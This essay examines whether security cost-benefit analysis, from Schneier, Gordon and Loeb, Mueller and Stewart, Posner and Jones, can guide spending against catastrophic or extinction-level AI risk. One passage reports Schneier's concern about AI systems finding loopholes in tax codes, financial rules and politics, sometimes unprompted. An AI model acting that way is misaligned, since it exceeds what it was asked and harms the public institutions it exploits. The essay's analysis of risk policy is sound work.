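# Does risk-based security economics apply to catastrophic and irreversible AI failures?

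## How security economics argues against worst-case thinking

Security economics studies how much protection is worth buying and who should pay for it. It treats a lock, a firewall or an airport search as a trade in which someone gives up money, time or liberty for a smaller chance of loss. The trade is good only if that reduction is worth more than what was given up. Economists call this comparison cost-benefit analysis. Worst-case thinking instead means acting as if the worst imaginable outcome were certain, however unlikely it is. Security economists object that this wastes money and often does harm.

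The argument has now reached AI, where some researchers fear a catastrophic failure, meaning a loss that AI causes on the scale of mass death, lasting loss of human control or extinction. An engineered pandemic could kill millions and still leave survivors to rebuild, while people could lose control of their institutions for good without anyone dying. Everyday talk of "doom" blurs these differences. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), some people use the word to mean literal extinction, and others include the collapse of civilization. Whether a method that works for burglaries and data breaches can also handle such losses depends on its assumptions.

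### The cost-benefit test

Bruce Schneier argues in *The Psychology of Security (Part 1)* (2008) that all security is a trade-off. Schneier is a security technologist who teaches public policy at Harvard, and he has been the best-known critic of worst-case thinking for two decades. His example is the bulletproof vest, which stops bullets very well, but which most people in peaceful countries are right not to wear because the cost and discomfort outweigh the small risk of being shot. Judging a security measure therefore means asking whether it is worth its drawbacks as well as whether it works. He adds that this calculation is easy with good crime statistics, and that insurance companies do it all the time.

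The sums start from the expected loss, which is the probability of a loss multiplied by its size, added up over all the possible losses. A firm with a 5% chance each year of a data breach that would cost it $2 million has an expected loss of $100,000 a year. A protective measure is worth buying if

p × L × r > C

where p is the yearly probability of the loss, L its size, r the share of the risk that the measure removes, and C what the measure costs per year.

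Suppose the firm can buy monitoring software that removes 40% of the risk. The software prevents $40,000 of expected loss a year (0.05 × $2,000,000 × 0.4), so the firm should buy it at $25,000 a year but not at $60,000, even though it is equally effective at either price. Rearranging the formula gives the break-even probability, C / (L × r), which is how likely the loss must be for the measure to be worth its cost. At the higher price, it is 7.5%. This is useful when nobody trusts the estimate of p, because the firm only has to decide whether the true probability is above or below 7.5%.

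Worst-case thinking amounts to setting p at 1. The software then appears to be worth $800,000 a year, twenty times its real value, and the firm would keep buying similar protections until it had no money left to address its other risks.

Schneier lists five places where people misjudge a trade-off: the severity of the risk, its probability, the size of the costs, the effectiveness of the countermeasure, and how well they can compare unlike risks and costs. The first four are L, p, C and r in the formula. The fifth matters because someone has to convert injuries, delays and deaths into money before using the formula. For deaths, American policy uses the value of a statistical life, about $10 million, which is meant for valuing small reductions in the risk of dying. Schneier argues that people err predictably, exaggerating rare and spectacular dangers and playing down common ones. This is how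 the United States came to spend tens of billions of dollars a year on terrorism defense while food poisoning killed 5,000 Americans annually and the Food and Drug Administration had a budget of $1.9 billion.

### The 37% rule

The test shows whether a particular measure is worth buying. Deciding how much to spend on protection in total is harder, and *The Economics of Information Security Investment* (Gordon and Loeb, 2002) gives the standard answer.

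They consider a firm that holds some valuable information. There is some chance that an attack comes, some chance v (the vulnerability) that an attack succeeds, and a fixed loss if it does. The firm cannot discourage attackers, so its security budget, z, can only lower the vulnerability. Gordon and Loeb assume that every extra dollar helps, that it helps less than the dollar before, and that no finite budget brings the vulnerability to zero. They also assume a risk-neutral firm, one that is indifferent between losing $100 for certain and running a 1% chance of losing $10,000. If an attack is sure to come, the firm's net gain from its budget is

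(v − S) × L − z

where S is the vulnerability that remains after the spending. This is the earlier test in other letters: (v − S) × L is the expected loss that the budget prevents, and z is the cost. The firm should keep spending until the last dollar prevents exactly one dollar of expected loss.

The best budget then depends on how fast S falls as spending rises. In one family of formulas that Gordon and Loeb study, S equals v / (αz + 1)^β, where α and β measure how much protection money buys. Suppose β = 1, α = 0.00001, and a firm will certainly lose $400,000 if it spends nothing. Its first $100,000 of spending halves the chance of loss, which saves $200,000. Another $100,000 would reduce the chance to a third but save only about $67,000 more, which is less than it costs. The best budget is therefore $100,000, a quarter of the expected loss. If the firm had started with a 50% chance of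 loss, the best budget would be about $41,000, or 21% of an expected loss of $200,000.

In a different family, S equals v^(αz + 1), and highly exposed information becomes very expensive to protect. With the same α and the same loss, the firm should spend nothing when its vulnerability is below roughly 10% or above roughly 70%. The value of spending depends on how much risk each dollar removes, so protecting against a large risk can be a poor investment if the money barely reduces it.

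For both families, Gordon and Loeb proved that the best budget never exceeds 1/e of the expected loss, about 37%, and is often much less. Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, apply the model to how much an organization should spend on controlling what its AI agents do. *Quantifiable & Comparable Evaluations of Cyber Defensive Capabilities* (2019), a survey of ways to measure computer defenses, objects that the 37% figure assumes a firm already knows which measures give the most protection for a given budget, which is the hardest question. A firm that chooses its measures badly can spend 37% of its expected loss and get little protection.

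Gordon and Loeb exclude catastrophes from their rule. They require the loss to be finite and smaller than some very large number, and they state that the model is not meant for national or public assets or for "other circumstances where a loss could be catastrophic". Their reason is that the model assumes a risk-neutral decision maker. When a loss is big enough, a sensible decision maker would rather pay its expected value for certain than gamble, and the more that person dislikes risk, the more protection is worth buying. They also list as a limitation that nobody has a good procedure for estimating a huge loss.

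Anyone who caps spending on AI catastrophe at 37% of the expected loss is applying Gordon and Loeb's rule to a case they excluded. The exclusion matters less for the basic test, p × L × r > C, because that test puts no cap on L. Risk aversion is a reason to pay more than the expected loss, but the probability of the loss still matters.

### Schneier's four objections

Schneier (2010) makes the polemical version of the case in an essay for CNN, *Worst-Case Thinking Makes Us Nuts, Not Safe*. A conference moderator had asked a panel of security leaders for their nightmare scenarios, and they gave the expected answers: attacks on the power grid, the financial system and communications. Schneier's own nightmare scenario was that people would keep talking about theirs. He makes four objections to worst-case thinking.

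Every choice has costs and benefits, but a person engaged in worst-case thinking looks only at what might go wrong and never compares them. For example, a parent might keep their children locked in the house because child predators exist. In the terms of the test, this parent has set p to 1 and ignored C.

Worst-case thinking also misplaces the burden of proof by requiring whoever proposes an action to show that the worst case is impossible, which nobody can show about anything. Yet later in the same essay, Schneier writes that people who propose a change should have to justify it against the status quo. These remarks are compatible, because justifying a change is much easier than proving it harmless. But together they are less favorable to AI developers than the essay's tone suggests, because a company that trains a far more powerful model is proposing a change. By Schneier's standard, it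 owes the public an argument that the expected benefits exceed the expected harms, though not a proof of safety.

The most quoted objection to worst-case thinking is that it can support either side of any question. If we build a nuclear power plant, it might melt down; if we don't, the power might run out and society might collapse. If planes fly near Icelandic volcanic ash, they might crash; if they stay on the ground, organs will arrive too late for transplant patients. Schneier makes the same argument about the invasion of Iraq. His pairs are not all equally balanced. A defender of worst-case thinking could reply that a meltdown is a more believable result of building a plant than social collapse is of not building one, but the defender would then be comparing probabilities, and so conceding that worst cases alone cannot settle the question.

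Finally, worst-case thinking leads people to treat a lack of evidence as a reason to act, because the less they know, the more they can imagine. Schneier criticizes Donald Rumsfeld, the defense secretary during the Iraq war, for his line that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence. People who won't wait for proof of a threat act as if an attack were imminent, which can start the conflict they fear.

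Schneier himself qualified this last objection. In the hours after the attacks of September 11, 2001, the American government grounded every aircraft in the country, solely because nobody knew how large the plot was. Schneier called the decision a perfectly reasonable trade-off, presumably because it was short and easy to reverse. This suggests that he objects to drastic measures that outlast the ignorance that prompted them.

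In the essay, Schneier hardly considers whether extinction is an exception to his argument. He lists the annihilation of the planet among fears that people tend to exaggerate, alongside terrorism and harm to children, and remarks that worst-case thinking suits "any fear that would make a good movie plot". This point about psychology gives no reason to think that the size of the loss is irrelevant.

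Unlikely failures still deserve thought, and Schneier also urges people to look for them. The security mindset is the habit of looking at a system as an attacker would and asking how someone could make it fail. Schneier's *The Security Mindset* (2008) contrasts it with good engineering, which involves thinking about how to make the system work. Defenders can use the mindset to list possible failures, then use cost-benefit analysis to decide which are worth paying to prevent.

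### Schneier on AI

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Schneier signed it. The headlines were all about extinction, and within days Schneier wrote in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI* (2023) that he did not think AI threatened human extinction. He grouped it with pandemics and nuclear war as "a risk worth taking seriously, but not something to panic over". He said he had read the statement as a comparison, meaning that the world could surely spend as much effort on AI risk as on future pandemics, which he called a really low bar. He conceded that he should have paid attention to "extinction" instead.

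Schneier did not deny that AI could cause a catastrophe. He was worried because AI and robots act directly on the physical world and are open to class breaks, in which a single flaw lets an attacker into every system of the same type at once. He was less worried about the long run, partly because he expected less dangerous machines to appear first and serve as a warning. An essay later that year on his website, Schneier on Security (2023), also argued that people should not dismiss the nightmare scenarios out of hand, but should weigh them against the benefits of AI and not let them distract from more immediate problems.

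This applies the 2010 position to AI, ranking the risk against others that compete for the same money. But Schneier's post gives no probability (p) or loss (L), so the ranking is a judgment rather than a calculation. His comparisons are also awkward, because nuclear war is the kind of loss that Gordon and Loeb left out of their model.

He has since sounded more worried about AI. In 2025 he endorsed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superhuman AI would kill everyone. Their research institute, MIRI, printed his endorsement in *New Endorsements for "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*. It mentions "the very real risks of AI" but not extinction. By November 2026 his concern was AI systems that find loopholes in tax codes, financial rules and politics, sometimes without anyone asking them to. In *AI Doesn't Have to Go Rogue to Break the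 World*, Schneier (2026) calls this different in kind from earlier hacking and says society is not ready for it.

### Four assumptions

The cost-benefit argument is hard to fault for burglary and data breaches. It assumes that losses are bounded, that someone can pay for them, that failures recur so we can learn from them, and that the threat is no better than the defender at finding weaknesses. A catastrophic AI failure could break each of these assumptions.

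If the loss L has a known ceiling, a small enough probability p makes the expected loss negligible. But if L is unbounded, even a tiny p can justify any expense, and the test leads to the same decisions as worst-case thinking.

In Gordon and Loeb's model, the loss is money that the firm itself loses. A firm that stands to lose $2 million has good reason to protect itself, and it can absorb the loss or insure against it. *Measuring the performance of investments in information security startups* (2024) describes an extension in which Gordon and colleagues also count the harm to outsiders, which raises the best budget by at most 37% of that expected harm. This larger budget is best for society, but the firm has no reason of its own to spend the extra money. A company also could not compensate the victims of a failure that killed millions.

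Security economists estimate probabilities from events that happen repeatedly. Gordon and Loeb cite a survey in which 91% of respondents had detected a computer security breach within the past year. When breaches are this common, insurers can price the risk and defenders can see which of their measures worked. Extinction would leave no one to revise the probability estimate, and people who had permanently lost control of AI systems could not use what they had learned.

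Gordon and Loeb assume that the probability of an attack stays constant whatever the firm does. *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks* (2025) more realistically lets attacks come in bursts, but they still don't respond to the firm's defenses. An optimizing adversary searches for the weakest point and adapts to the defenses. When *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022) includes a rational attacker, the 37% limit disappears, and the defender may do best to spend as much as the entire potential loss.

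That attacker is still a human with a budget. Yudkowsky's *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017) argues that a force which selects for strange states of a system can search possibilities the system's designer never imagined. Security professionals are starting to face a practical version of this problem. Hall's *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight* (2026) reports that several of them answer the extinction warnings by calling for tighter oversight and better security practice, not panic. Hall also observes that existing practice developed against human adversaries, who have to sleep, and that nobody built the internet to withstand continuous probing by AI agents.

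## The break-even test for homeland security and the "one percent doctrine"

Officials and economists have already argued about worst-case thinking once, with more than a trillion dollars at stake. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, Vice President Dick Cheney proposed that the American government treat a small chance of nuclear terrorism as a certainty. In *Balancing the Risks, Benefits, and Costs of Homeland Security*, political scientist John Mueller and civil engineer and risk specialist Mark Stewart (2011) calculated how many attacks the country's new security spending would have to prevent each year to be worth its cost.

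### A one percent chance

In November 2001, CIA Director George Tenet briefed Cheney and Condoleezza Rice, the national security adviser, on intelligence reports suggesting that Osama bin Laden and his deputy had met a radical Pakistani nuclear scientist in Afghanistan. According to the journalist Ron Suskind in *The Untold Story of al-Qaeda's Plot to Attack the Subway*, Cheney said that the country had to find a new way to deal with a "low-probability, high-impact event". If there was a 1% chance that Pakistani scientists were helping al-Qaeda build a nuclear weapon, he said, "we have to treat it as a certainty in terms of our response".

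Suskind named his book *The One Percent Doctrine* after this remark. In a passage he read aloud for PBS NewsHour's *The One Percent Doctrine*, he says Cheney had separated analysis from action, which American foreign policy had always kept together. Analysts could still believe the chance was 1% while the government acted as if it were 100%. According to The American Prospect's *Doctrinal Errors*, the rule made mere suspicion the official standard and guided American policy for years.

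Tenet remembered the exchange differently in his memoir, which Mueller and Stewart quote. In his account, a CIA analyst said that al-Qaeda probably had no nuclear weapon but that he could not promise it, and Cheney answered that a 1% chance meant "you have to pursue it as if it were true". Pursuing a lead may only mean investigating it, which costs little, whereas the version in Suskind's book could justify a war.

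In the cost-benefit test, the doctrine raises p from 0.01 to 1, which makes every countermeasure look a hundred times more valuable than it is. The true value may still be large. Mueller and Stewart put the loss from a nuclear explosion in the middle of Manhattan at up to $5 trillion, and a 1% chance of that is an expected loss of up to $50 billion. But Cheney's 1% was the chance that scientists were helping al-Qaeda, which would still have had to finish a bomb, smuggle it in and set it off. His rule also can't handle a 1% chance that the response would start a wider war, because it would treat that as a certainty too.

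### 1,667 attacks a year

Mueller and Stewart ask whether the gain in safety was worth the money, using the same formula as the firm with the monitoring software. They think "are we safer?" is the wrong question, because posting even one guard at one door makes a country safer.

They measure the cost as the increase in yearly government spending between 2001 and 2009. Federal homeland security spending rose by $50 billion after inflation, intelligence spending on domestic security by about $15 billion, and state and local spending by about $10 billion, for a total of $75 billion. They leave out private spending, passengers' time in airport lines, and the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan.

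Mueller and Stewart assume that the security measures in place before 2001, together with a more watchful public, removed 50% of the risk, and that the new spending removed another 45%. They consider this very generous to the government, because the cheapest and most effective measures usually come first. Passengers and crew overpowered the shoe bomber in 2001 and the underwear bomber in 2009, and a street peddler reported the car bomb in New York's Times Square in 2010.

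They put the loss from an attack like the one planned for Times Square at $100 million, which they call a high estimate. The break-even number is then

$75 billion / (0.45 × $100 million) = 1,667 attacks a year

The spending would have had to stop more than four such attacks every day. For larger attacks, the required number falls:

| Loss per attack | Example | Break-even frequency |
|---|---|---|
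| $100 million | Times Square, had the bomb worked | 1,667 a year |
| $1 billion | | 167 a year |
| $5 billion | London bombings of 2005, at most | 33 a year |
| $200 billion | September 11 | about one every 14 months |
| $1 trillion | Nuclear explosion at a port | one every 6 years |
| $5 trillion | Nuclear explosion at Grand Central Terminal | one every 30 years |

Each row shows the same $167 billion in yearly losses, divided into attacks of a different size. Mueller and Stewart round the September 11 figure to one attack a year.

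Their 45% should be 90%. They define p as the chance of an attack with the older measures still running, but the 45% is a share of the risk that would exist with no protection at all. The older measures leave 50 percentage points of that risk, and the new spending removes 45 of them. On that reading, every break-even figure halves, to about 830 Times Square attacks a year or one nuclear attack every sixty years. This makes no practical difference for car bombs, but it lowers the break-even probability of a nuclear attack from 3.3% to 1.7% a year, which is not far above Cheney's 1%.

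Mueller and Stewart point out that their 3.3% is a harder condition to meet than Cheney's figure, because it is the chance, every year, that al-Qaeda could explode a bomb in a crowded American city. They add that anyone who thinks a nuclear attack is that likely should spend the money on preventing nuclear terrorism instead of on general protection. The formula supports this, since a program that reduced a 1% yearly chance by only a tenth would be worth up to $5 billion a year.

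Actual terrorism fell far short of the upper rows of the table. In the years after 2001, Islamist extremists killed 200 to 300 people a year worldwide outside war zones, while about 320 people a year drowned in bathtubs in the United States alone. An American had about a one in 3.5 million chance per year of dying in a terrorist attack. Insurers, who had their own money at risk, charged a median premium of $9,541 in 2009 to cover a $303 million property, which implies a yearly chance of destruction below one in 30,000. This implied chance may be too low because the federal government was backing the insurers.

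The test can also use lives saved instead of attacks prevented. In a summary of their book *Terror, Security, and Money*, Mueller and Stewart (2011) say that the spending would have had to save nearly 11,500 lives a year. This is $75 billion divided by $6.5 million per life, the value they use in their work on aviation. At the $10 million now common in American policy, the spending would have had to save 7,500 lives a year.

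### How officials left out probability

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls it "probability neglect" when people focus so much on a frightening outcome that they stop asking how likely it is. Mueller and Stewart found several forms of it at the Department of Homeland Security. The department concentrated on worst cases such as a nuclear bomb in Manhattan, although it spent most of its money defending against much smaller attacks. They searched its publications extensively and found no estimate of the likelihood of an attack beyond words such as "high", "imminent" and "persistent".

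When the department did include likelihood, it often added it to the other scores when it should have multiplied. It scored a possible target out of 80 for vulnerability and consequences and out of 20 for the likelihood of attack, then summed the two. A tower that nobody will ever attack could therefore total 80 points (80 + 0), while a station that is certain to be attacked could total 70 (50 + 20). The tower would get priority for protection even though its expected loss is zero.

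Ranking targets also does not show how large the risk is. New York is more likely than Columbus, Ohio, to suffer a terrorist attack, but it is also more likely to suffer a tsunami, and that comparison alone would not justify building a sea wall. Mueller and Stewart argue that officials also exaggerated the importance of targets by calling ordinary facilities "critical infrastructure", and exaggerated the abilities of terrorists, whom one homeland security secretary described as an existential threat.

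Their complaint has independent support. Congress asked the National Research Council, an advisory body of scientists, to examine the department's methods. In 2010 the council's committee advised placing "only low confidence" in most of the department's risk analyses, except those for natural disasters, where the department had good data and models. *Terror, Security, and Money* (Mueller and Stewart, 2011) also describes a dispute over railroad security. One company complained that a new rule ignored how rarely anyone attacks a rail car, and the agency in charge replied that it had not tried to quantify the rule's benefits because "risk is dynamic".

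### Cockpit barriers, armed pilots and air marshals

Some security spending passes the break-even test. Stewart and Mueller (2013), in *Terrorism Risks and Cost-Benefit Analysis of Aviation Security*, applied the test to three defenses against hijackers who want to crash an airliner into a building. One is a secondary barrier, a light gate that blocks the way to the cockpit while the reinforced door is open. The others are air marshals, armed officers who travel among the passengers, and a program that lets volunteer pilots carry guns.

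A new defense can only remove the risk that existing ones leave. Stewart and Mueller assume that each of eleven checks before boarding stops a hijacker 10% of the time. They also assume that passengers stop one 5% of the time, the crew 10%, police officers who happen to be on board 1%, and the hardened cockpit door 75%. A hijacker would then get past all of these defenses about 7% of the time. Adding a barrier that stops three-quarters of the remaining attempts would cut the hijacker's chance of success by 5 percentage points. Marshals would stop almost any hijacking they were present for, but they were on only about 5% of flights. Even if they were on 10%, they would cut the chance of success by less than one point, which the study rounds up to 1%. Armed pilots, on perhaps 25% of flights, would cut it by about 2 points.

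With a loss of $50 billion per attack, the results are:

| Measure | Yearly cost | Risk removed | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secondary barriers | $13.5 million | 5% | 0.5% a year |
| Armed pilots | $22 million | 2% | 2% a year |
| Air marshals | $1.2 billion | 1% | 240%, or 2.4 attacks a year |

Barriers are therefore worth the cost if at least one such attack would succeed every 200 years without them. For armed pilots, the threshold is one every 50 years, and for marshals it is more than two a year. Even if both the loss and the marshals' effectiveness were twice as high, the threshold for marshals would be one every 20 months. Stewart and Mueller suggest installing barriers, doubling the budget for armed pilots and cutting the marshals' budget by three-quarters. Keeping all the marshals as well would cost another $900 million a year and remove only 0.1% more of the risk.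 That extra spending would be justified only if there were at least 18 attacks a year.

Many of these inputs are guesses, as Stewart and Mueller acknowledge, and the layers may not work independently. Terrorists who give up on airliners can also turn to restaurants or airport security lines, as an article in Vox notes. But the gap between the barriers and the marshals is so wide that doubling or halving the costs doesn't change the ranking. In a later study by Stewart and Mueller, police, bomb-sniffing dogs and the PreCheck screening program passed, while the marshals failed again, as did the officers who watch passengers for suspicious behavior.

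### Risk aversion, side effects and deterrence

Gordon and Loeb left catastrophes out of their model because a sensible person would pay more than the expected loss to avoid ruin. Stewart and Mueller reply that this is true of individuals, who cannot absorb bankruptcy or death, but that governments can spread a loss across a whole economy. American budget rules accordingly call for agencies to use expected values. President Obama similarly said in 2010 that the country could absorb another terrorist attack, even one on the scale of September 11.

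This is a good answer for a loss of $200 billion. It is weaker for a loss of $5 trillion, about a third of yearly American output at the time, and it fails if the loss destroys the government that was supposed to absorb it.

The calculation already addresses much of another objection, that an attack does far more harm than its death toll and property damage suggest. Stewart and Mueller assign $200 billion in losses to September 11, of which about $30 billion is physical damage, $20 billion is the value of the lives lost, and the rest is damage to the wider economy. They leave out the wars that followed, but accept that if an attack sets off a war as costly as the one in Iraq, the break-even point falls to about one attack every thirty years, the same as for a nuclear bomb.

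In *The curse of the Black Swan*, Mueller and Stewart (2016) argue for restraint because a shocking event has extreme consequences mainly through how people react to it. In 1985, a bomb on an Air India flight from Canada killed 329 people, 280 of them Canadians. Relative to population, that was nearly as large a loss as the United States suffered in the September 11 attacks. Canada tightened airport security and opened a police investigation, but did not invade another country. Mueller and Stewart also cite an estimate that airport security delays lead enough travelers to drive instead of fly to cause 500 extra deaths a year, more than Islamist terrorism causes annually outside war zones.

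Restraint helps only when the reaction does most of the damage. It would have prevented much of the damage from September 11, but it would not undo the deaths from a nuclear explosion or an engineered pandemic.

Defenders of the spending can also say that terrorism is rare because the spending works, and nobody can count the attacks that terrorists never attempted. Mueller and Stewart respond by applying a common convention, under which a risk becomes unacceptable when it kills one person in 100,000 each year. To reach that threshold without the spending, terrorism would have to kill more than 3,000 people a year in the United States, equivalent to a September 11 every year. Even if every plot exposed since 2001 had succeeded, the toll would have been much lower.

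Counts of exposed plots leave out anyone the defenses deterred from plotting, so the evidence from before 2001 matters more. The country spent far less on security then, and attacks were still far less frequent than that. A new technology has no such earlier period for comparison.

### Posner's case for spending more

The same method can support spending more on catastrophes. In *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* (2004), Richard Posner, a federal judge known for applying economics to law, examines four dangers, including asteroid impacts. Parson (2007) writes in *The Big One* that the worst cases of these dangers "could end advanced human civilization or worse". Posner (2008) argues in *Public policy towards catastrophe* that policymakers pay too little attention to disasters that would cause enormous losses but have a very low or unknown probability.

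In *Efficient Responses to Catastrophic Risk*, Posner (2006) supports some precautions against tsunamis but not others. He judges that better warnings and emergency services would have saved many lives in the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami, for less than the average loss to be expected from tsunamis. Moving people away from the coast would have saved more, but in most places it would have cost too much, because yearly costs must be compared with yearly expected losses. If a $100 billion disaster strikes once a century, its expected loss is $1 billion a year. A measure that costs $2 billion a year therefore fails the test, even though its yearly cost is far less than the damage from one disaster.

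Posner reaches a different conclusion from Mueller and Stewart because he was writing about dangers that received little attention, while they were writing about terrorism, which had received an extra $75 billion a year. Mueller and Stewart too would move money from counterterrorism to flood protection and vaccination.

Posner was less consistent on terrorism. In an online discussion in December 2005, a reader who lived five miles from the White House said that a car was more likely to kill him than a terrorist, and asked whether the government should ban cars. Healy (2005), in *Posner forgets himself again*, reports that Posner now thought probabilistic analysis unsuited to radical uncertainty, and accuses him of abandoning the method that made him famous. The accusation seems fair for bombings and shootings, which happen often enough to estimate their probability. The probability of nuclear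 terrorism is harder to estimate because it has never happened. *Thinking about the indeterminate*, a review of Posner's book in Issues in Science and Technology, observes that when risk analysts cannot estimate a threat, economists cannot work out the best way to divide the money, though they can still help to frame the questions.

### Extreme events and a short record

Nassim Nicholas Taleb calls an event a "black swan" if it lies outside ordinary expectations and has an extreme impact. If such events dominate history, as he believes, an average of past attacks is a poor guide to the future. Mueller and Stewart reply that people tend to mistake an aberration for the first of many. After the September 11 attacks, American intelligence agencies expected a second, more devastating wave, which never came. Hardly any terrorist act before or since has done even a tenth as much damage as those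 attacks.

The reply is persuasive about the fears of 2001 but less informative about larger attacks. *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events* (2012) explains that because big events are rare, the data are least reliable at the top of the range, where accuracy matters most. The wrong statistical model can severely underestimate the probability of these events.

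If the true chance of a nuclear attack on an American city were 3.3% a year, the break-even figure for the whole $75 billion, the country would still have a 71% chance of going ten years without one and an 18% chance of going fifty. A decade without an attack is therefore weak evidence that the risk is below the break-even point. For Times Square attacks, the break-even rate is 1,667 a year, and one week without an attack would be enough to rule that rate out.

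The case against homeland security spending is strong because most terrorist attacks do limited damage and happen often enough that we can count them. The case also depends on capping the loss at $5 trillion. With a loss of $500 trillion, the same spending would break even at one attack every 3,000 years, and no record of terrorism is long enough to show whether the real risk is higher or lower than that.

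## What ordinary cost-benefit analysis says about AI extinction risk

Mueller and Stewart's costliest attack, a nuclear explosion at Grand Central Terminal, would cost $5 trillion. Human extinction would cost far more, even in a calculation that counts only American deaths. The United States has about 330 million people, and at $10 million each, the value of a statistical life, the loss comes to $3.3 quadrillion. Suppose the country spent $75 billion a year, as much as it added for homeland security, on measures that removed 45% of the risk of extinction. The break-even probability would be

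$75 billion / (0.45 × $3.3 quadrillion) ≈ 0.005% a year

or about 1 in 20,000, compared with 3.3% for a nuclear attack on Manhattan.

The value of a statistical life can be applied to a risk that threatens a whole country because each person is paying for a small reduction in their own risk. Spending $75 billion a year costs each American $227, and at the break-even point it removes a 1 in 44,000 chance of dying that year. This is comparable to an ordinary safety purchase such as a smoke alarm. Economists derive the value of a statistical life from similarly small risks, using evidence such as the extra pay that people demand for dangerous work. The calculation doesn't require the country to pay $3.3 quadrillion, the value it assigns to the lives of the whole population, which is more than a hundred times the country's yearly output.

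Some low estimates of the risk are high enough to pass the cost-benefit test. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, list an estimate of 0.38% from superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting contests. If that covers the rest of the century, it averages about 1 in 20,000 a year, which is the break-even point. Someone who thinks extinction very unlikely can therefore favor spending tens of billions of dollars a year to prevent it. The weak part of the example is the 45%, since nobody knows how much extinction risk $75 billion would remove.

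### Jones's spending model

The fullest version of this calculation is in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025). It begins with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up nearly 4% of its GDP in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%. Many experts think the risk of an AI catastrophe over the next decade is at least that large. Jones thinks the comparison shows how to approach the problem, though he doesn't claim that 4% was the right response to Covid. If a life is valued at $10 million, an American should be willing to pay up to $100,000 to avoid a 1% risk of death, which is more than annual US GDP per person.

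In his model, a society divides its income between consumption and mitigation, meaning spending that lowers the risk of extinction. The danger strikes once, at the end of a period of several years, and if people survive it they enjoy the rest of their lives. They give no weight to future generations. As in Gordon and Loeb's model, the best budget is the one at which the last dollar just pays for itself. Jones rearranges this condition into

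s / (1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life

where s is the share of income that goes to mitigation. Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when mitigation spending rises by 1%. The value of life is in years of consumption: $10 million is about 180 times the $56,000 that an average American consumes in a year.

To illustrate, Jones assumes a 1% risk and an effectiveness of 0.01, which means that spending 1% more would lower the risk only from 1% to 0.9999%. The right-hand side is then 0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%. Society should therefore spend almost 1.8% of its income on mitigation, even though the measures are weak, because what they protect is so valuable.

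For larger budgets, Jones has to assume how the risk changes as spending grows. In his baseline case, spending can remove at most half of a 1% risk that arrives after ten years, and a sum equal to one year of GDP would remove half of that removable share. The best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year until then, which lowers the risk to 0.67%. Jones also ran 10 million simulations, drawing the risk from between 0% and 2%, the removable share from between 0% and 100%, and the value of life from between $5 million and $15 million. The best spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in about two-thirds of the runs and zero in the other third, where the risk was tiny or spending did little to reduce it. In the baseline case, the best spending falls to zero if the risk is 0.1% instead of 1%, or if spending is a fifth as effective.

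These percentages are too high, judged by Jones's own value of life. Spending 15.8% for ten years would cost an average American about $88,000 in consumption and reduce the risk of death by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 at $10 million per life. In the full model, Jones mistakenly counts ten years of results but only one year of cost, because the figure of 180 compares the value of a life with one year of consumption. That comparison suits the 1.8% illustration if the spending lasts a year, but in the full model the spending lasts ten.

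With all ten years of cost included, the best spending in the baseline case is zero, because even the first dollar buys only about 40 cents' worth of safety. The same mismatch inflates the 8.1% average. But with Jones's other baseline inputs unchanged, some mitigation is worthwhile once the risk exceeds about 2.4%. At 5%, the lower of the two median answers in the survey of AI researchers he cites, the best spending is about 8% of GDP a year. Even if the risk is only 1%, society should spend nearly 3% of GDP a year if it values one future generation in the modest way Jones suggests.

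### What the money would buy

Economists can measure consumption and estimate the value of life from wages. The size of the risk is a matter of expert opinion, and how well such estimates can be defended is a separate problem. There is even less evidence on how effectively spending would reduce the risk, so Jones lets the share of removable risk that a year's GDP would eliminate vary from 0% to 99%.

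In the slides *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*, Danial Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, praises Jones for taking on an important problem despite the lack of data, but questions the 0.01 figure and the comparison with Covid. People knew what Covid deaths were and what staying at home cost, whereas it is unclear what a huge AI safety budget would achieve. Climate change is a more predictable threat, yet by Lashkari's figures the United States devotes only 0.6% to 1.2% of its spending to it. Lashkari adds that the survey answers may reflect overconfidence and the wording of the questions, and that people will learn more about the danger as they adopt AI, so they needn't fix a budget at the start.

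Whether spending to reduce extinction risk is worthwhile depends heavily on how effective it is. One percent of American GDP is about $280 billion a year, or $2.8 trillion over a decade. To break even, spending that much must lower the risk of extinction by 0.085 percentage points, about a twelfth of a 1% risk. Under Jones's baseline guess, it would lower the risk by only 0.033 points.

Other researchers think spending would achieve much more. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, consider nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI together, and define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least 5 billion people. They propose measures costing less than $400 billion over a decade, which they judge would lower the chance of such a catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. Since the catastrophe would kill at least five people in nine, each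 American's risk of death would fall by about 0.055 percentage points, saving 181,500 American lives on average. Even using the lowest value of life in the Transportation Department's range, $7 million, and a steep discount rate of 7% a year, they put the benefit at $646 billion.

They consider a reduction of 0.5 percentage points more realistic than 0.1. With a 0.5-point reduction, a value of $11.8 million per life and a 3% discount rate, the benefits are more than twenty times the cost. Like Jones, they give no weight to people who don't yet exist. They think voters would never accept the sacrifices required by a policy based on the value of all future generations, and that if this value had no limit, no budget would be large enough.

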